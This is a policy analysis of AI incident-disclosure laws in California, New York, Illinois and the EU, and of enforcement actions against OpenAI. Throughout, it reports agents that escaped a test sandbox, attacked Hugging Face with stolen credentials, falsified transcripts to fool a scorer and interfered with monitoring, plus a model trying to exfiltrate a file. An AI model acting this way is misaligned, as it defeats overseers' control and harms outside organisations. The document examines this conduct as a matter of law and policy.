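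OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn. Duball reports that one of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face reviews, so the dismissals may also have made candour look risky to staff.

A lab's incentive to report an incident depends heavily on whether it expects someone else to find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab loses 4 units by reporting a break-in itself and 10 if an outsider exposes it. Reporting is the better choice if the chance of exposure is above 40%. If the chance is only 10%, the lab loses 1 unit on average by staying silent, so it will say nothing. OpenAI was almost certain to be exposed over the Hugging Face break-in, so it had a strong incentive to report it.

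If prosecutors and journalists treat volunteered reports so harshly that reporting a break-in hurts a lab 80% as much as being caught hiding it, the lab will report only when the chance of exposure is above 80%. They can avoid discouraging disclosure, without excusing the break-in, by reserving their harshest treatment for labs that knew about an incident and hid it.

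## What do the disclosure laws require?

A lab that expects nobody to discover an incident has little reason to report it unless the law requires it to. California has required labs to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models. The state laws require labs to publish much of what they used to publish voluntarily, but let each lab decide how much safety is enough. They also define a reportable incident so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified.

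### California's SB 53, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and even a prototype that is never released can qualify. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

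A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. The statute lists the subjects but sets no standard for them. For example, a lab could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it seldom uses outside assessors.

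The developer must also follow its framework and review it at least once a year. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so it could apply a weaker rule for weeks before outsiders learn of the change.

Every frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The requirement applies when a lab makes a model available to others, except when it gives the model to an outside evaluator for testing.

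A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models used inside the lab. It must do so every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027, so a lab can comply with the law without the public learning that it had an incident.

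SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence them for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The whistleblower section protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. California's general whistleblower law still protects staff in other roles who report violations.

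If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements about how developers manage that risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

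Under SB 53, large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller companies that have trained a frontier model must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the law sets no fine for them if they don't.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. It would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

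The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not ban releasing dangerous models. The amendment lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, from the original $10 million and $30 million described in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, which brings the definition closer to California's.

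Most of the remaining duties in New York's act match California's almost word for word, but New York has a shorter deadline for incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A lab that has the relevant facts therefore cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

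New York also creates a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has registered with this office, named its main owners and paid its share of the office's running costs. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including rules on what labs disclose after an incident. This power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office can respond to new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature.

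Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The duty to publish and follow a framework also starts in 2028.

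The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a lab's auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The lab may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would bar a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic and owns one of Anthropic's evaluators.

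The lab must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may require the auditor to read it on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, so officials may never see passages the auditor considered important.

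The auditor checks whether the lab has substantially met its disclosure duties and followed its framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the lab's models are safe, so a lab with an undemanding framework could pass. But the audits should help outsiders tell whether labs follow their frameworks.

### The European Union's AI Act

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU goes further for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold.

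Article 55 of the act requires developers of these models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the models adequately against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The mitigation requirement is a substantive safety rule, because a developer can break it by leaving a serious risk unaddressed, even after describing that risk honestly. The European Commission can order tests of a model and restrict or withdraw it from the market.

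The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to write and follow a safety framework, to send the AI Office a report on each model, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators. They also agree to file a first incident report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies that do not sign have to satisfy the Act in some other way.

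Most of this information goes to the regulator. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European rules may therefore give officials more information than California's do, but give the public less.

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 tells California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria, by 1 January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations must have expertise in assessing AI risks and be independent of the companies they assess, though they may charge those companies market rates. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing organizations for reasons such as conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity.

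AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters. CIO Dive reports that the bill also includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

SB 813 creates a framework for independent assessments of AI, which *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the first in the nation. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly leaves developers free not to hire a verifier. A lab that hires one does gain something, because if someone later sues over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A Californian designation may also help an auditor show the competence that Illinois requires, and California's criteria for designation are due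 just as the Illinois audits begin.

### The laws side by side

The table shows which kinds of obligation each law places on AI labs. A dash marks a detail that is unclear.

| Law | Applies from | Disclosure duty | Duty to follow own policy | Outside verification | Substantive safety rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation |
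| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines August 2026 | Yes, mostly to the regulator | Through the Code, for signatories | Partly, through the Commission and the Code | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
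| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | No, only for verifiers | No | Optional | No | None for labs |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by January 2029 | No | No | Optional | No | — |

A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million (3% of revenue) in the EU, while California can seek at most $1 million (0.01%) for one violation. California would have to prove 300 separate violations to reach the EU's limit.

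### Would a lab have to report the Hugging Face attack?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, and an event has to fit only one of the definition's four parts. In July 2026 only California's law was in force, but the same reasoning would apply to a similar attack under the other two laws. The table applies each part to the attack, which apparently injured nobody.

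| Part of the definition | Does the attack fit? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | No | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | Almost certainly not | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | No | "causing death or bodily injury" |
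| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Arguable | "deceptive techniques", and the exception for some evaluations |

In all three laws, a catastrophic risk must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face involved both a cyberattack and a loss of control, but no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. A prosecutor could argue that a catastrophic risk materializes as soon as such conduct does any harm, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would make the numerical thresholds almost meaningless.

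OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the attack falls outside the loss-of-control part of the definition because nobody was hurt. If the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers and a patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it.

A prosecutor would have the best argument under the deception rule, because it requires no injury. The agents broke out of a controlled environment, but mainly by exploiting technical flaws, which is not obviously deceptive. They used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, whereas the law concerns deception of the developer. They also falsified small parts of some transcripts, which comes closer to what the rule covers, but they seem to have wanted to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

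OpenAI could also point out that all this happened during a test. The law excludes deception only if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so on a close reading the exception would not apply to agents that deceived OpenAI during it. If a court read "this behavior" more loosely, to cover any misconduct in a hacking test, the exception would apply and OpenAI would not have had to report anything.

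Even then, the deception must have happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on an outside company are fairly good evidence of such a risk, but the statute provides no way to measure it. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that it did not have to report the attack. This fits Constantin's account that California's rules had not required disclosure, though the wording is more open to dispute than that account suggests.

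The exception for tests would not cover OpenAI's two cases from October 2026 in which agents interfered with monitoring, because the agents were doing ordinary work at the time. The dispute would then be about whether the agents were deceptive or merely mistaken, and whether they had increased the risk of catastrophe.

If the attack on Hugging Face did count, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If that was 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois would have expired on 23 July. A regulator might count from an earlier date, since OpenAI knew by 5 July that someone had taken administrator-level control of one of its services. An earlier date would be easier to argue for under the "reasonable belief" test used in New York and Illinois than under California's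 law, which refers to "discovering" the incident.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways. It includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. If the agents had exposed many Europeans' personal data, for example, a regulator could argue that this was such a breach.

But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. At least one of the models in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had planned an isolated test, even though the agents ended up acting outside it. OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on the exclusion for any agents that ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

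OpenAI's August proposal to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing would avoid most of these arguments, because whether it applied would depend on what the agents did to the victim, not on whether anyone was hurt or deceived.

### What federal law requires

CNA reported in September 2026 that the United States has no federal law specifically for developers of the most capable AI models, and no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A lab that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no duty to tell federal regulators.

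Some general laws can still apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. OpenAI was not publicly traded in July, but the rule could apply to Anthropic if its planned share offering goes ahead. The Federal Trade Commission could use its power over deceptive practices against a company that conceals known security weaknesses. All 50 states also require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.

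Members of Congress have also proposed a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would impose a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. This would be a substantive safety rule rather than a reporting requirement. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026, and Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

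### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could also weaken or replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut some federal broadband funding to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

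In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The proposed statement is not a statute, so California's law remained in force in December.

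The White House can still discourage states from passing new laws. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill resembling SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

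In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

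SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mostly cover those three subjects. The quoted phrase alone does not make clear whether a state law already enacted would count as "new". On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

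Technology companies want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, since his association counts 131 that states enacted in 2025. It applies less to laws on catastrophic risk, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the three states define their main terms almost identically.

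The states have also prepared for a federal reporting system. California and New York can let developers satisfy state incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, though New York would still receive a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. That probably improves the chances that Congress will set a federal minimum rather than override state laws completely. But a minimum would also lead to disputes. If the federal law gave labs 15 days to report an incident and made the report public, while a state gave them 72 hours and kept it secret, someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

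## How have the laws and the labs' own statements been enforced?

Of the three state laws on catastrophic AI risk, only California's SB 53 applied in 2026, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with several releases that year. But when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he brought claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

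The table lists the main steps that watchdogs, officials and campaigners took in 2026. A dash marks a detail that is unclear.

| Date | Who acted | Target | Law | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project | OpenAI | SB 53 | Public accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | OpenAI | Consumer-protection law | Subpoena |
| September | The Midas Project | OpenAI | SB 53 | Public accusation over GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
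| End of September | California's attorney general | OpenAI | — | Subpoena |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs | — | An official confirmed an inquiry |
| 12 November | Four advocacy groups | Five AI companies | Unfair Competition Law | Lawsuit |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Lawsuit |

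### The first accusation under SB 53

The Midas Project made its first accusation less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework seemed to require. Under SB 53, such a lapse could bring a fine of up to $1 million, whereas a year earlier it would probably have brought only criticism.

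OpenAI denied any breach, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It concluded that this model could not, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because its previous, less advanced model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

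OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence if the wording is unclear, because courts are usually reluctant to fine a company for breaking a rule that it could fairly have read another way. But OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project says it should have. SB 53 would have let it do so just by publishing the new version with a justification. A lab that clarifies its rules only when it releases a model can choose the meaning that suits that model.

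The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court itself. Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Midas Project's second accusation is simpler because it concerns something missing from OpenAI's system cards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

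OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The three system cards use OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and don't give a tier for any of the four risks.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's description | The foundation of its approach to the most serious risks | An explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements |
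| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Ratings in the three system cards | Yes | No |

OpenAI probably has two frameworks because it answers to more than one government. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to align its rules with those of similar democracies and noted that it had already said it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The four risks in the new framework are the ones listed in the Code for companies to assess.

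Loss of control is the most important missing category, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before Astra's release. Astra's system card does cover the subject. It reports how often the model attacked decoy targets, and includes the British government's finding that the model sometimes attacked targets outside a simulated test. But without a tier, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised for a model with those results.

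OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It may have assigned the tiers privately. In that case, it could have followed its framework and failed only in its separate duty to publish summaries of its risk assessments. If it never assigned them, it broke a promise that SB 53 makes binding. Bonta could use a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers.

Having two documents also makes it harder to know what the law requires OpenAI to do. The February dispute was about the Preparedness Framework, which includes OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. If only the newer document now counts, that promise may have become voluntary again. Bonta could argue that the two documents together form OpenAI's framework, but a lab could avoid this dispute by keeping all its legal promises in one document.

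If Bonta sued and a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would risk at most $3 million. If the court counted each of the four missing tiers in each release as a separate violation, the limit would be $12 million. Both sums are small for a company that spends billions on its models, so the embarrassment of losing would probably matter more.

### California's case against OpenAI

State prosecutors began with letters and subpoenas. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August about the attack on Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, who joined the coalition, said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although the company said the agents had escaped from an internal test. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold) reports that he was investigating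 whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws.

Bonta served his own subpoena at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by any state over the agents' attacks.

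The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told people about its own precautions. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gave the public and its customers several misleading assurances:

- It put appropriate safeguards in place throughout development.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them breaking out and doing real damage.
- It kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

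Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Under California law, he has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. He does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements.

The exact wording of each statement will therefore matter a good deal. A company that says it uses secure sandboxes has not necessarily guaranteed that nothing will escape them. A claim of constant oversight is harder to reconcile with the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed or set aside between May and July. But "oversight" can mean several things. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests.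 OpenAI could argue that its automated monitors were oversight, though most people would probably take the word to mean that someone was paying attention to the alarms.

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, and plaintiffs can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. The $2,500 penalties that Bonta requests come from the Unfair Competition Law.

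The nuisance claim allows Bonta to challenge the testing itself, regardless of what OpenAI said about it. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI may reply that its agents harmed a limited number of organisations and that the wider danger never materialised. Bonta argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time.

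Bonta wants both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay penalties for each violation. At $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant. It would be $5 billion if the court instead counted one violation by each defendant for every one of a million people who read a misleading assurance. Courts have considerable freedom in counting violations, so nobody can reliably predict the total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The order to make its testing safe could cost OpenAI more than any of these, since it would affect every model the company develops.

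OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. It also says it has notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The Vanguard USA also reports that an Alibaba model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test by Cohere, another AI company. Misbehaviour by other labs' agents does not rebut the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests. It is a better argument against the nuisance claim, because if unsafe testing is a nuisance, Bonta should explain why he has sued only one of the companies doing it.

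California had some financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a projected surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued anyway, though an elected official can gain politically from challenging an unpopular industry.

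### The advocacy groups' case against five companies

Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, but they are seeking a court order rather than money. They argue that the companies do not understand their own systems, cannot reliably control them and have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

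The groups rely heavily on the companies' warnings. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". They also list recent incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to Philadelphia's police, which the press attributed to an Anthropic model.

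This suit would be broader than Bonta's deception claim because it would cover careful and careless labs alike and would not depend on a gap between a company's words and its conduct. It would also be harder to win. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they have lost money or property, and a forecast of catastrophe does not meet that requirement, even if the defendant made it. A judge may also hesitate to decide how an entire industry should develop its technology. But the groups can sue without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

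### Federal and European inquiries

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Such an inquiry does not mean the FTC believes anyone broke the law.

A European Commission request for information is a milder step than a lawsuit, because it involves no accusation. But under the EU's AI Act, a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules.

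The EU's AI Office may also have information that Californians lack, because the reports it receives under the Code of Practice could include risk assessments that are not in OpenAI's public system cards.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Deception law applies to a voluntary promise when people can reasonably take it as a description of what the company does. If the company acts differently and leaves the promise in place, a prosecutor can sue it for misleading people, even though it was free to make no promise at all.

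The FTC has long used this reasoning against companies that break their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such charges in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. In federal deception cases, a company usually gets an order for its first offence and a large penalty only if it violates that order.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could become enforceable in the same way. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force of its own, NDTV Profit reported, though Trump called it "morally binding".

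The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in 2023 that the FTC could act against companies that broke their earlier White House commitments, and the same argument applies to the accord. A signatory would be making a false statement of fact if it told customers that an outside auditor was checking its controls when it had hired none. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a signatory that hired a lenient auditor, because that company would have done what it said.

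The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to care whether anyone audits the agent's maker, but a student using a free chatbot may never have heard of the accord. The agency may also be unwilling to bring a case. In July it proposed declaring that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws, and it has not yet publicly accused anyone as a result of its inquiry. State attorneys general can act under their own deception laws without the FTC's permission.

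A lab can avoid most of this risk by withdrawing a promise openly. Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its broad pledge to pause, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it misled anyone about the pledge after that. Deception law can only make a lab keep a promise or abandon it publicly.

### Does enforcement punish candour?

Labs could learn from these cases to say less and make less precise promises, because opponents can quote a lab's warnings against it. Bonta uses OpenAI's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence against the company. The advocacy groups' lawsuit included Anthropic's warning about insurers two days after Anthropic filed that warning.

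But OpenAI would have known about the danger even if it had not disclosed it. Plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test results in court, and those may be more damaging than a blog post. A company can also be sued for staying silent. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

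Labs have more reason to worry about reporting incidents. After OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, he described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office referred to "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA. Those phrases make the figure sound like 80 attacks on other people's computers, which is not what OpenAI admitted. Another lab might reasonably decide to define "loss of control" as narrowly as it can.

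SB 53 creates a similar problem for safety frameworks. It does not require precise rules, so it is hardest on labs that write them and then break them. OpenAI promised numbered tiers, so anyone can see that they are missing. If it had promised only to consider loss of control where appropriate, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. Legislators could fix this by requiring every large lab to assign and publish ratings on a common scale.

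So far OpenAI has not obviously become less open. After the February accusation it published a more specific framework, although European rules encouraged this. In October, after Bonta's subpoena, it disclosed that two of its agents had interfered with monitoring, and it signed agreements with four outside evaluators on the day he sued. But Bonta cited the two incidents against OpenAI, which has had only a few weeks to react. Its September disclosure policy is another promise that could be used against it. Reuters quoted the company as saying it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

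Prosecutors can reduce the danger by focusing on false assurances. A deception claim would be weak against a lab that truthfully writes "we test agents in isolated environments, and some have escaped." The lab could still face a nuisance claim, but for the escapes themselves rather than for disclosing them.

### What enforcement has changed

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, no court had ruled on either California lawsuit, and OpenAI could still run its tests as it chose. If the Midas Project is right, the threat of fines did not make OpenAI follow a framework it had published weeks before the first of the three releases.

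OpenAI made most of its improvements before Bonta sued. It published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack two days after Alabama's subpoena, but a report that long must have taken weeks to prepare. It promised its disclosure policy after outside researchers exposed its agents' use of a German wiki. Pressure from prosecutors may have sped up some of this, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the attack itself, the press and worried customers.

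The clearest result of enforcement so far is that the public knows OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The company gave the figure to Bonta's office, and he put it in his complaint. California got that number without winning in court, but it will probably need a ruling or a settlement to get the details.

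## Does compulsory disclosure work, and is it enough?

The laws on catastrophic AI risk are too new for anyone to measure whether they reduce it. Other industries have had voluntary safety programmes and compulsory disclosure for decades, and researchers have studied the results with far more data than a dozen AI labs can provide.

### Promises in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme led its members to pollute less.

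Responsible Care was much like the labs' safety frameworks. Each company set its own targets for cutting pollution and assessed its own progress. The association did not require outside checks, and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the emissions expected from a factory of the same size in the same industry.

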